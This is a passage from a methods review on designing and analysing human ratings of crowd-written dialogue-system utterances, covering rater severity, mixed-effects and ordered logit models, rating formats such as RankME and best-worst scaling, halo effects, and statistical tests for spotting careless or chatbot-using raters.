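The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. Suppose three people rate 1,000 utterances, with one rating per utterance. If the variance of a score is 1 and differences in rater severity account for a fifth of it, severity adds 0.2 / 3 = 0.067 to the variance of the overall average, while everything else adds 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.0008. Recruiting more raters would therefore improve the average much more than rating more utterances.

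When the same people rate two groups of texts, how harshly each person rates doesn't affect the comparison, but their preferences can, since a rater may like one system's style more than other people would. Steen and Markert simulated studies of summarization systems that were equally good on average, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three people judged every summary, ordinary significance tests gave false positives in about 40% of the simulations, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 workers, the rate was still about three percentage points too high.

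Readers often cannot check for this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations and found that only 26 fully described who judged what. Of the 49 evaluations that used crowd workers, only six did.

Ideally, the same people would rate all the utterances being selected from. In the earlier example, with a variance of 1 for true quality, 1 for rater severity and 0.5 for other error, a score needs six raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 if different people rate each utterance. Two raters are enough if they rate every utterance and only the order matters. But nobody can rate 50,000 utterances, so developers need a compromise in which each rater's items partly overlap with other raters' items.

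Riley and colleagues rotated seven raters through seven groups of documents, or "buckets", to rate translations from English to German. Raters A, B and C took the first bucket, B, C and D the second, and so on until G, A and B took the last. Raters A and D never rated the same bucket, but each can be compared with B and C. The English–Chinese data had two buckets, each with its own three raters. If one of those buckets scores higher, the ratings alone are not enough to tell whether its translations were better or its raters more lenient.

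Steen and Markert deliberately used separate blocks. Each block contained all five summaries of five articles, three workers judged it, and no worker could join another block. This design is good for comparing systems, because every worker judges every system equally often, but it would be a bad way to pick the best articles from the whole collection. Riley and colleagues found that a similar rule, under which one rater judges all systems' versions of the same document, roughly doubled stability in the English–German data compared with assigning translations without any grouping. A developer comparing text prompts with picture prompts could do the same by giving each rater both kinds of utterance for the same meaning representation (MR).

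Overlap helps only if each rater scores enough utterances. In the example with a severity variance of 1, subtracting each rater's average raises the reliability of a single score from 0.40 to 0.59 if everyone rates nine randomly assigned utterances. Reliability reaches only 0.44 with three utterances each and falls to 0.33 with two, because an average of two scores mostly reflects which utterances the rater happened to see.

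### Models that account for raters

A mixed-effects model avoids this by correcting less when there is less evidence. It estimates ordinary effects, such as the difference between two collection methods, along with "random" effects for raters and items, which it treats as draws from a wider population. Müller and colleagues' crossed model is a mixed-effects model.

The same caution applies to the items. For an utterance with k ratings, the simplest version of the model estimates true quality as

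estimate = overall average + Rk × (utterance's average − overall average)

Suppose the overall average is 4 and R is 0.30. An utterance that two people each rated 5 gets an estimate of 4.46, while one that averages 4.8 across eight people gets 4.62. Sorting by plain averages would wrongly rank the first utterance above the second.

This version still treats the scale points as equally spaced. Steen and Markert instead used an ordered logit model, which resembles the approach that Howcroft and Rieser recommend:

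log odds of a score of c or lower = threshold for c − (system + rater + document)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Each score has its own threshold, so the steps between scores can differ in size. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5 and all other effects are zero, the probability of a 4 or lower is 62%. It rises to 82% for a strict rater with an effect of −1 and falls to 38% for a generous rater with an effect of +1. Steen and Markert also let each rater's preferences among systems vary, which protects against the false differences in their simulation.

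Developers who prefer a simple test can average the scores within each separate block and treat each block as one observation. Steen and Markert found that this lost no power when there were enough blocks. But the task has to be designed with separate blocks from the start, because letting workers rate as many items as they like will not produce them.

Another option is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, since it helped most in studies that ignored their other advice. The method also assumes that all raters saw equally good items, and it fails for a rater who gave every utterance the same score, because their standard deviation is zero.

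An analysis that ignores who gave each score can make a study look far stronger than it is. In the social media data, workers rated comments in batches of 20. In simulations, Pandita and colleagues needed 500 ratings to tell the two models apart by how well they matched the majority label when they ignored the batches, but 2,500 when they kept each batch together.

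## Which questions and which scale give the most reliable ratings?

A developer who cannot afford 10 or 30 ratings per utterance can try to make each rating more reliable by changing the question or the way raters answer it. Most experiments on rating formats used computer-written text, so their results may not apply to text written by crowd workers.

### Five ways to rate three utterances

Suppose a rater judges how natural these descriptions of The Wrestlers sound:

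- A: "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers."
- B: "The Wrestlers has cheap prices and a customer rating of 1 of 5."
- C: "The Wrestlers is expensive place and all the customer loves."

The same opinion might look like this in five formats:

| Format | Rater's task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | Choose a point from 1 to 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Continuous scale | Mark a position between 0 and 100 | 92 | 75 | 20 |
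| Magnitude estimation | Give a number relative to a reference sentence worth 100 | 120 | 100 | 25 |
| Ranking | Put the texts in order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the best and the worst | Best | | Worst |

A rater who thinks a text falls between 4 and 5 has to round on a Likert scale but not on a continuous one. In magnitude estimation, raters score each text relative to a reference sentence set at 100, with no upper limit. A text that seems twice as good as the reference gets 200, and one that seems half as good gets 50.

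Ranking records only the order of the utterances, which removes differences in how severely raters score. But three excellent utterances would still be ranked first, second and third, so a developer can't tell from ranks alone which utterances to discard.

Best-worst scaling normally uses sets of four. As *You are an expert annotator* (2024) explains, choosing the best and the worst of four texts settles five of the six possible comparisons and leaves open only which of the middle two is better. Each text appears in several sets, and its score is

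score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

An utterance that appears in eight sets, wins five and comes last in one scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5.

### Magnitude estimation and RankME

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser compared three rating formats: a six-point Likert scale, plain magnitude estimation, and a new method called rank-based magnitude estimation (RankME), in which raters give magnitude scores that also rank the competing outputs against one another. They used the first 100 outputs from each of three systems built for the E2E restaurant task and collected scores in every format from three crowd workers per output.

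They ran each format twice, once with all three criteria in one task and once with a separate task for each criterion. The table gives the intraclass correlations (ICCs).

| Criterion and task | Likert | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, joint | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness, separate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality, joint | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quality, separate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
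| Informativeness, joint | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness, separate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

When raters judged each criterion in a separate task, RankME was the most reliable format on every criterion. To reach the same reliability as Likert scales, it needs about a fifth as many ratings for naturalness and a third as many for quality. The paper does not specify whether its ICCs describe one rating or an average of three, but these ratios are the same either way. To reach a reliability of 0.8 for naturalness, a developer would need 30 Likert or 6 RankME ratings per utterance if the ICCs are for single ratings, and 88 or 17 if they are for averages.

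When raters answered all the questions together, the format made little difference, and RankME reached an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of only 0.11 for naturalness and 0.10 for quality. For quality, separating the Likert questions raised the ICC by 0.39, and then replacing the Likert scale with RankME raised it by another 0.27. A developer who can make only one change should probably separate the questions, although raters then have to read each utterance once per criterion.

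Informativeness is the exception, with the three formats almost equally reliable in separate tasks. The highest figure in the table, 0.93, comes from joint Likert questions about informativeness. Raters can check informativeness against the meaning representation (MR), so they rely less on personal standards and a refined scale has less to correct. That explains the small differences between formats but not why the joint version did best. The paper offers no explanation and gives no margins of error.

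More reliable ratings did not always separate the systems better. Only RankME produced a clear order of all three systems on quality, but plain magnitude estimation separated them better on informativeness. Neither method produced a clear order on naturalness.

### Forty raters per format

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested similar formats on open-ended conversation. They took 50 exchanges from the discussion site Reddit, generated three replies to each with different models, and had 40 workers per format judge the replies for readability and coherence. The formats were:

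- a six-point Likert scale
- magnitude estimation in which the human reply was always worth 100
- magnitude estimation in which a program calculated a different value for each human reply
- a ranking of the three replies, which they call best-worst scaling

Their ICCs, at up to 0.95, look far better than RankME's, but they are almost certainly for averaged ratings, not single ones. The paper does not state which, but the reliability of a single rating should not depend on the size of the group, and the ICCs were lower in both subgroups than among all 40 workers for every format and criterion. For Likert readability, the consistency ICC was 0.75 for all 40 workers, 0.58 for the 15 who took longer than average and 0.61 for the other 25. If 0.75 is the reliability of an average of 40 ratings, one rating has a reliability of 0.07, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.53 for 15 workers and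 0.65 for 25, which is close to the reported values.

The table converts the agreement ICCs into estimates for one rater. The last column is the correlation between readability and coherence.

| Format | Readability, 40 raters | Coherence, 40 raters | Readability, one rater | Coherence, one rater | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Magnitude, fixed reference | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
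| Magnitude, varying reference | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The apparent gap between the two experiments disappears. The best single-rater figure here is 0.32. RankME's 0.42 for naturalness is either a single-rater figure itself or equivalent to a single-rater figure of 0.19.

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that Likert scales gave the lowest agreement and consistency. The table supports this for agreement, which counts differences in raters' severity as error. Ranking removes these differences, and rescaling the magnitude scores before the analysis may have done the same. For consistency, the Likert scale reached 0.75 on readability, the same as ranking, and 0.83 on coherence, slightly higher than ranking and magnitude estimation with a varying reference. Only magnitude estimation with a fixed reference was clearly more consistent.

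That advantage is large even on consistency, where one worker using the fixed reference matched about six Likert workers for readability and more than two for coherence. The task did take longer, averaging 43 minutes instead of 33. However, the paper marks the 0.95 as its only main ICC that is not significant at the 0.001 level. That makes little sense for so high a value from 40 raters, so the ICC or the test may be wrong.

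The correlation of 0.79 is also worrying, because it suggests that raters who used a reference hardly distinguished readability from coherence. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on a given number. But a reference that is always worth 100 cannot by itself make some replies score higher than others on both criteria. Comparing each reply with a human one may instead have encouraged raters to form a single judgement of how far it fell short. If so, the more reliable ratings partly reflect an overall impression of each reply.

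Anchoring is a bigger risk when the reference value varies between conversations. If raters stay close to the value they see, their scores will rise and fall together, and the ICC will increase even though their judgement hasn't improved. Developers who use reference sentences should therefore give them all the same value.

### Finer scales

RankME differs from a Likert scale in several ways, so its success doesn't show that raters need a finer scale. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared scales more directly, using human-written text. Ten workers per format rated how positive or negative 100 Amazon product reviews were. The ICC for a single rating was 0.74 with either seven labelled points or a slider, and 0.64 with a blank line on which workers clicked. For the average of ten ratings, the ICC was 0.96 with the seven points or the slider and 0.94 with the line. The slider was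 the fastest format, but it was no more reliable than the seven points.

The number of points also seems to matter little. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same 12 graduate students score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The ICC for the whole panel was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, respectively. It was highest on the 0–100 scale for summaries and on the 0–5 scale for chatbot answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the effect of the range but not of rounding.

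What people judge can affect reliability far more than the scale does. When Han and colleagues used their slider to rate conversational replies, some written by people and some by models, the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3. The same kind of slider had worked well for reviews, where most readers can tell whether the writer was pleased.

### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

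If finer scales don't explain RankME's advantage, having raters compare outputs might. The evidence favours comparison, but the gains often take more effort than they first appear to.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compares the two methods for scoring the sentiment of words and phrases. With equal numbers of annotations, scores from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for a rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. But each of its annotations covers four terms, so annotators read about 20% more terms than with the rating scale. This hardly matters for single words, but reading takes much of the time when utterances are several sentences long, so most of the saving could disappear.

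Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found that the same experts agreed more when they chose between pairs of Chinese paintings than when they scored paintings from 1 to 5. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. Each expert made 3,060 comparisons but gave only 250 scores, which would by itself favour comparison. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained after they equalised the number of judgements.

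The gains were smaller in an experiment on translation, which is closer to rating utterances. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professionals judge each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for agreement on which translation was better.

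| Languages | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice of the better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better of two translations was barely more reliable than marking errors in each one separately, though Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less. All the reliability values are low partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

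Seeing texts together had a clearer benefit for consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% if they saw them side by side. With crowd-written data, if two workers both call The Wrestlers expensive, seeing both texts at once could make a rater less likely to penalise one and overlook the other. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) extends this approach to more than two translations at once, which also speeds up the work.

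However, comparing systems isn't always more sensitive than rating them one at a time. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested five ways of evaluating dialogue systems and found that none was best overall. Choosing between two replies worked well when the systems clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the conversation. Rating one system at a time worked better when the systems were similar but differed slightly in quality, such as two models of different sizes.

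For selecting data, combining comparison with scoring makes the most sense. The E2E dataset has more than eight utterances per meaning representation on average, so raters could see several of them together and score each relative to a fixed reference sentence. The comparison would help to rank utterances with the same content, and the reference would help to show whether even the best one was good enough. Zhao and colleagues similarly take the order of paintings from comparisons and use the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to fix positions on the 1-to-5 scale.

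### Do separate questions measure separate qualities?

In the 2016 experiment, ratings of naturalness and phrasing correlated at 0.84, but it was impossible to tell how much of this was due to a halo effect. *RankME* provides better evidence because it compares ratings from questions asked jointly and separately.

| Criteria | Task | Likert | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Joint | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
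| Naturalness and quality | Separate | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Joint | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Informativeness and quality | Separate | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Informativeness and naturalness | Joint | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Informativeness and naturalness | Separate | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Separating the questions removed the correlation between naturalness and quality. Noise alone doesn't explain this. If errors in the two scores are independent, the highest correlation they can show is

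maximum correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

For RankME's separate questions this is √(0.42 × 0.68) = 0.53, so there was room for a substantial correlation, but none appeared.

The correlation between quality and informativeness ratings, however, rose to 0.74, close to the maximum their ICCs allow, √(0.68 × 0.82) = 0.75. If the ICCs are for single ratings and the correlations are for averages of three, the maximum is 0.90, but the two criteria are still closely related. When asked to rate overall quality, raters mostly judged whether the text matched its MR, although the question also mentioned grammar and fluency.

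The likely reason is that raters saw the MR when they judged quality and informativeness. For naturalness, the researchers hid the MR in the separate task but not in the joint one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from separating the questions and how much from hiding the MR. A developer can easily do both. Asking about overall quality as well would add little if raters already judge content with the MR in view.

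Müller and colleagues found overlap on a larger scale among their 18 criteria for the film dialogues. They calculated the correlations between average scores and grouped the criteria that rose and fell together. Thirteen of the 18 fell into three groups:

- satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase
- user control, adaptability and attentiveness
- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

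They also describe the three groups as merging into one general impression of quality, which they call a pronounced halo effect. Humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty and explainability remained separate.

Some of the overlap is surely real, since accurate recommendations are useful and satisfying. The five separate criteria may be less distinct than they look, because they include the four least reliable of the 18, and noise in the scores weakens their correlations with other criteria.

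Müller and colleagues did not ask the questions separately, but the ratings they released allow a partial test for a halo effect. A halo effect is likely if workers' satisfaction scores follow their own accuracy scores much more closely than they follow other workers' accuracy scores for the same dialogue, even after correcting for how harshly each worker rates. If both relationships are about equally strong, accuracy and satisfaction probably are correlated.

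Müller and colleagues recommend keeping a small core of stable criteria, such as satisfaction and usefulness. This saves money because raters don't have to answer 13 questions that measure three or fewer distinct things. But a developer should not drop a criterion only because it usually correlates with the others, since rating is meant to catch exceptions such as a fluent utterance that gives the wrong price.

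Splitting a question can also make ratings less reliable. When Han and colleagues replaced one negative-to-positive scale with separate questions about negative and positive feelings, the ICC of a single rating fell from 0.74 to 0.60 on scales with labelled points. Separate questions help when raters would otherwise blend different qualities, but splitting one quality into two questions gives raters an extra chance to be inconsistent.

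### What "informative" and "natural" mean

Two experiments can use the same name for a criterion but measure different things. In the 2016 experiment, raters judged informativeness by whether the utterance provided enough useful information about the venue. In *RankME*, they judged it by whether the utterance provided all the useful information from the meaning representation (MR). Utterance C could score well on the first question but should score badly on the second. Raters can answer the second question only if they can see the MR.

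Even that wording doesn't catch added information. "The Wrestlers is a cheap riverside pub with poor reviews" includes everything in the MR but adds a location and a type of venue. The researchers therefore added two checkboxes, one for missing information and one for added information. The results ranked the systems differently, with TGen first on missing information and Slug2Slug first on added information. Developers who want to repair data also need this distinction, because the two kinds of error require different corrections.

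Dušek and colleagues later used RankME to evaluate 21 systems in the E2E competition. They asked about quality and naturalness but dropped informativeness, because the human-written training texts often left out part of the MR. This was a reasonable way to avoid penalising systems for copying their training data, but those omissions are a reason to ask about informativeness when rating the training data itself.

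Raters judged naturalness in both years by answering the same question, whether a native speaker could have produced the utterance. This is a yes-or-no question, but they had to answer it on a six-point scale or with a magnitude score. One rater might use a 3 to mean "probably not" and another to mean "yes, but a careless one". This may partly explain why naturalness was the least reliable criterion in RankME's separate tasks. Describing what each point means, or accepting yes or no, would make the answers easier to interpret.

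Raters of whole dialogues also need to know whether to judge each reply or the conversation. Smith and colleagues note that rating every reply draws attention to small differences, while problems such as repetition only emerge over several turns. They also cite psychological research showing that the beginning and end of a sequence disproportionately influence overall judgements. A single score for a long dialogue may therefore barely reflect a mistake in the middle.

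Pilot tests can help choose the wording. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier project that tried several phrasings of its questions and kept the ones raters agreed on most. This is useful when all the phrasings ask about the same quality. Otherwise it favours whichever question is easiest to answer. For example, raters would hardly ever disagree about whether an utterance mentions The Wrestlers, but their answers would not show whether it sounds natural.

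## How are careless or dishonest raters found without removing honest dissent?

Some raters click at random, some give everything the same score, and some now ask a chatbot for the answers. Developers want to exclude these people before averaging the scores, but honest raters with unusual tastes can look similar in the data because they also often disagree with other raters.

### What the usual safeguards miss

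| Safeguard | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention check ("choose 4 here") | Finding people who do not read | People who skim for the checks |
| Item with a known answer | Finding people who ignore the content | Careless answers to harder items |
| Repeated item | Finding random clicking | The same score for everything |
| Minimum time | Finding people who click straight through | Anyone who waits |
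| Cap on items per worker | Limiting one person's influence | Many careless people doing a little each |
| Better pay | Giving people a reason to keep the job | People who cheat whatever the pay |
| Qualification test | Finding people who misunderstand the task | People who pass and then stop trying |

Attention checks rarely remove dissenters, because passing them doesn't depend on taste, but they can remove attentive people who make occasional mistakes. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which crowd workers labelled posts about well-being, put three checks among every 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. That threshold is sensible, because an attentive person who misses one check in 20 would fail at least one of three about 14% of the time, but at least two less than 1% of the time.

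Known-answer items work better for some criteria than for others. Whether an utterance matches its meaning representation (MR) usually has a definite answer, but how natural it sounds has a definite answer only at the extremes. Known-answer items for naturalness therefore have to be clearly natural or clearly unnatural.

The effect of pay is hard to isolate. Müller and colleagues paid over £9 an hour and had to remove few workers, but they had no lower-paid group for comparison.

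Strict combinations of these tests can discard more than half the data. For *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) judged whether a machine could truthfully say certain lines. Each survey had 15 short dialogues, with four questions about each on a five-point scale, and had to pass four tests:

- The ninth dialogue repeated the third, and the squared differences between the two sets of answers could add up to no more than 8.
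- The answers had to vary, with a standard deviation of at least 0.33.
- The 13th dialogue was clearly possible or clearly impossible according to the instructions, and the ratings could not be far on the wrong side.
- Anyone who gave low ratings on the page that asked for an explanation had to write more than a few words.

Only 47% of surveys passed, but the other 53% were not necessarily careless. A rater who changes one answer by three points fails the repeat test (3² = 9), while someone who clicks at random passes it about 22% of the time. Gros and colleagues found that people who had given a 3 chose 3 again only about half the time, compared with over 80% for a 1 or a 5. A rater may therefore fail the repeat test only because the repeated dialogue was hard to judge.

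The tests also let poor work through. Gros and colleagues read 215 of the explanations that passed, all from pages with at least one middling or low score, and found 80 unclear, including "It is very useful and also comfortable".

Researchers can also screen raters with a qualification test before the work starts. In 2022, DeepMind researchers who were training a model to support its answers with quotations asked 100 crowd workers to judge 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged. They admitted the 24 workers who agreed with them at least 85% of the time on whether an answer was plausible, whether the evidence supported it and which answer was better. After three more rounds they had a pool of 113 people, who supplied all the training data.

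Twenty pairs are too few to separate good raters from slightly worse ones. If there were no ties, a worker had to match the researchers' choice of the better answer on at least 17 of the 20 pairs. Someone who would match them 90% of the time in the long run fails that test 13% of the time, and someone who would match them 80% of the time passes it 41% of the time.

The test also selects for taste. There is a fairly definite answer to whether a quotation supports a claim, but often none to which of two sound responses is better. People who pass tend to share the researchers' preferences, which is a problem if the ratings are meant to represent readers in general.

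### Tests that do not need a right answer

In *Crowdsourcing Language Generation Templates for Dialogue Systems*, Mitchell, Bohus and Kamar (2014) looked for careless raters without assuming that the majority was right about naturalness. They had collected paraphrases for a robot that gives directions in an office building. Five workers judged whether each paraphrase had the same meaning as the original and scored which was more natural. The researchers then applied two tests to the 151 of the 230 workers who had done at least 20 tasks.

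The first test checked whether workers favored option A or option B. The paraphrase was randomly assigned to A or B, so an honest worker should choose each about half the time, even if they always prefer the original. Six workers were outliers, with scores more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. The test catches people who always click A, and honest dissenters can fail it only by chance. But it misses people who click at random, because they favor neither option.

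The second test counted how often a worker disagreed with all four other workers on whether the meaning was the same. It can find random clickers. Suppose careful workers say "same" 90% of the time, independently of one another. A careful worker will then be the lone dissenter in about 7% of tasks and a random clicker in about 33%. An honest but strict reader who says "same" only 70% of the time will be the lone dissenter in about 20%, and so risks removal too. The test will miss someone who always clicks "same", because that worker will almost never be the lone dissenter.

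Four workers failed the second test, including one who had also failed the first, so Mitchell and colleagues removed nine people. Both cut-offs were relative, so failing them doesn't show that a worker was careless. The second removed the top 2.5%, which is four out of 151 people however careful they all are. If the lopsidedness scores followed a normal distribution, the first would flag seven or eight. A better test would calculate how likely each worker's pattern is to arise by luck. For example, a worker would prefer option A in 45 of 60 comparisons by luck less than once in 5,000 times.

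The nine people made up 4% of the workers but gave 9% of the judgements. Mitchell and colleagues had capped each worker at 5% of the tasks, which limited the damage the nine could do. If the cap meant 5% of the 4,562 comparisons, each of which needed five workers, one person could give at most 1% of the judgements, so all nine must have worked almost up to the limit.

The order test works only when raters compare two texts. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, developed a test for raters who score one conversation at a time. Each worker on MTurk chatted with six systems in random order and scored each conversation from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. Five systems were genuine, and the sixth gave replies drawn at random from other conversations, with some words swapped for words from elsewhere. If a worker did not score the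 sixth system significantly lower than the others (p ≥ 0.05), the researchers discarded that worker's ratings.

Workers do not have to agree with each other to pass, so they can hold any opinion about the five genuine systems. The test also catches workers who give everything a high score. Ji and colleagues say that many workers try this, and point out that they pass when the known-answer items are all good.

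About 70% of the 249 workers passed in the first round, but only 56% of 248 passed in a second round with the same set-up. That gap is too large to be chance, so the quality of the crowd can change a lot from one recruitment to the next. Even so, the systems' average scores correlated at 0.97 between the two rounds. In all three rounds that Ji and colleagues ran, the workers who failed took slightly longer per conversation than those who passed, so requiring a minimum time would have missed most of them.

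Some of the workers who failed were probably honest, because each worker gave only seven scores to the damaged system and 35 to the others. If those scores varied independently, a worker who tended to score the damaged system one standard deviation lower would still fail between a fifth and a third of the time.

Developers could adapt this test to collected utterances by replacing a few words in an utterance and showing each rater both versions, some distance apart. For example, "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers" could become "The Wrestlers offers riverside coffee, but isn't family by customers". Strict and generous raters would do equally well, but a rater clicking at random on a six-point scale would score the original higher in all of five such pairs only about 1% of the time.

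### Estimating the raters and the answers together

Another approach is to estimate how accurate each rater is without any known answers. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates. Suppose that raters A, B and C mark 20 utterances as good or bad:

| Number of utterances | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
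| 3 | good | good | good |
| 3 | bad | bad | bad |
| 1 | bad | good | good |
| 1 | good | bad | bad |
| 3 | good | bad | good |
| 3 | bad | good | bad |
| 3 | good | good | bad |
| 3 | bad | bad | good |

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at the true label. This makes 10 utterances good and 10 bad.
2. Estimate how often each rater is right, separately for good and bad utterances. Here A is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and B and C are right 70% of the time.
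3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each utterance is good or bad. For each possible label, multiply the share of utterances with that label by the probability of every rater's answer if the label were true.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

A called one utterance bad, and the other two raters called it good. Half the utterances have each label, so the label frequencies cancel out. If the utterance is good, A is wrong and the others are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. If it is bad, A is right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. The probability that it is bad is 0.081 / (0.049 + 0.081) = 62%, even though two of the three raters called it good. After a second round, this probability is 75%.

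If the calculation continues, A's accuracy eventually reaches 100%, while B's and C's fall to 60%. Twenty utterances are far too few to justify that conclusion, and a larger dataset would usually give less extreme figures.

When there is a right answer, the method can recognise a rater who calls everything good, because it estimates separate error rates for good and bad utterances. Such a rater is equally likely to answer "good" whether the utterance is good or bad, so their ratings have no effect on the result.

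Assuming one true label causes problems when raters are judging a matter of taste. If the question was whether they liked the phrasing, the table could show three attentive people with different preferences. The method would still treat A's preferences as the correct labels and 40% of B's and C's opinions as mistakes.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, split into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% who truly disagreed about some items. The more items the groups disagreed on, the less often the Dawid-Skene model and its relatives recovered the minority's opinion. Ivey and colleagues proposed a model with a separate true label for each group. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the actual figures, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a popular successor to Dawid-Skene that assumes one true label.

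The simulation favours their model because both assume that everyone in a group holds the same opinion. The developer also has to know which groups matter. Nationality might explain a preference for "in which city?" over "in what city?", but no obvious group explains why some readers dislike chatty restaurant descriptions.

Filters of this kind perform poorly on real opinions too. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers by other means. One contains judgements of harmful language from 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other contains the opinions of 207 MTurk workers about their work, and 40 of these workers were spammers. The filters were MACE, CrowdTruth (which measures agreement while allowing for ambiguous items), and each person's average kappa with everyone else.

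On the opinions about work, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On harmful language, MACE and kappa helped a little if they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. When a filter removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest raters.

Fleisig and colleagues found that many methods for detecting spammers assume they answer at random, but real spammers tended to answer less randomly than honest raters. Most spammers' answers looked ordinary, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. A spammer who keeps giving the most common answer can agree with other raters more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. The study's exact percentages are uncertain because the original checks may have mislabelled some people as spammers, but the findings are a good reason not to remove a fifth of the raters for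 low agreement.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding how subjective a task is before choosing how to handle disagreement. For restaurant utterances, that could mean using Dawid-Skene for ratings of whether the text matches its meaning representation, and damaged copies for ratings of naturalness and phrasing.

### Agreement after removing those who disagree

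Removing raters for low agreement also makes the agreement among those who are left poor evidence of reliability. In *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017), Sharma, El Asri and colleagues asked 18 people to score how appropriate sentences were for a dialogue system. They removed seven people with kappas below 0.1 and reported kappas for the 55 pairs among the remaining 11. The removal rule guaranteed that all 55 would be above 0.1. Of these, 28 were above 0.3, which the paper describes as fair agreement.

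Some of the seven may well have been careless, but the same procedure would raise the agreement figures even if everyone had been careful. Suppose that 11 people prefer full sentences and seven prefer short ones, and that kappa is 0.5 between people with the same preference and 0 between people with different preferences. The average over all 153 pairs is 0.25. Removing the seven raises it to 0.5, although nobody's ratings have become more accurate.

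The selection also affected later results. Sharma and colleagues used ratings from the remaining 11 people to evaluate automatic quality measures. They split these people into two groups, whose scores correlated at 0.98 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other, and used these correlations as the human standard for the automatic measures. The standard would probably have been lower if they had kept all 18 people.

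Choosing raters on one set of items and measuring their agreement on another would remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from shared taste, because 11 people who like full sentences will also agree on new items. A paper should therefore report agreement before and after any removals, how many raters were removed, and why.

### Raters who use chatbots

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured chatbot use most directly, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 1% of the submissions. About half of those involved a rating, a choice or another answer from a fixed range, so workers used ChatGPT for more than writing.

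The figure could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT every week, or too low, because about three quarters of them also used other chatbots, which the histories do not cover.

Individual tasks can be much worse than this average, especially if they require writing. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from three Prolific studies in 2025 and found that about 9% of 928 participants had submitted text they apparently hadn't typed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and suspected chatbot use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. Each platform had only about 50 participants, so the 8% is four people, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

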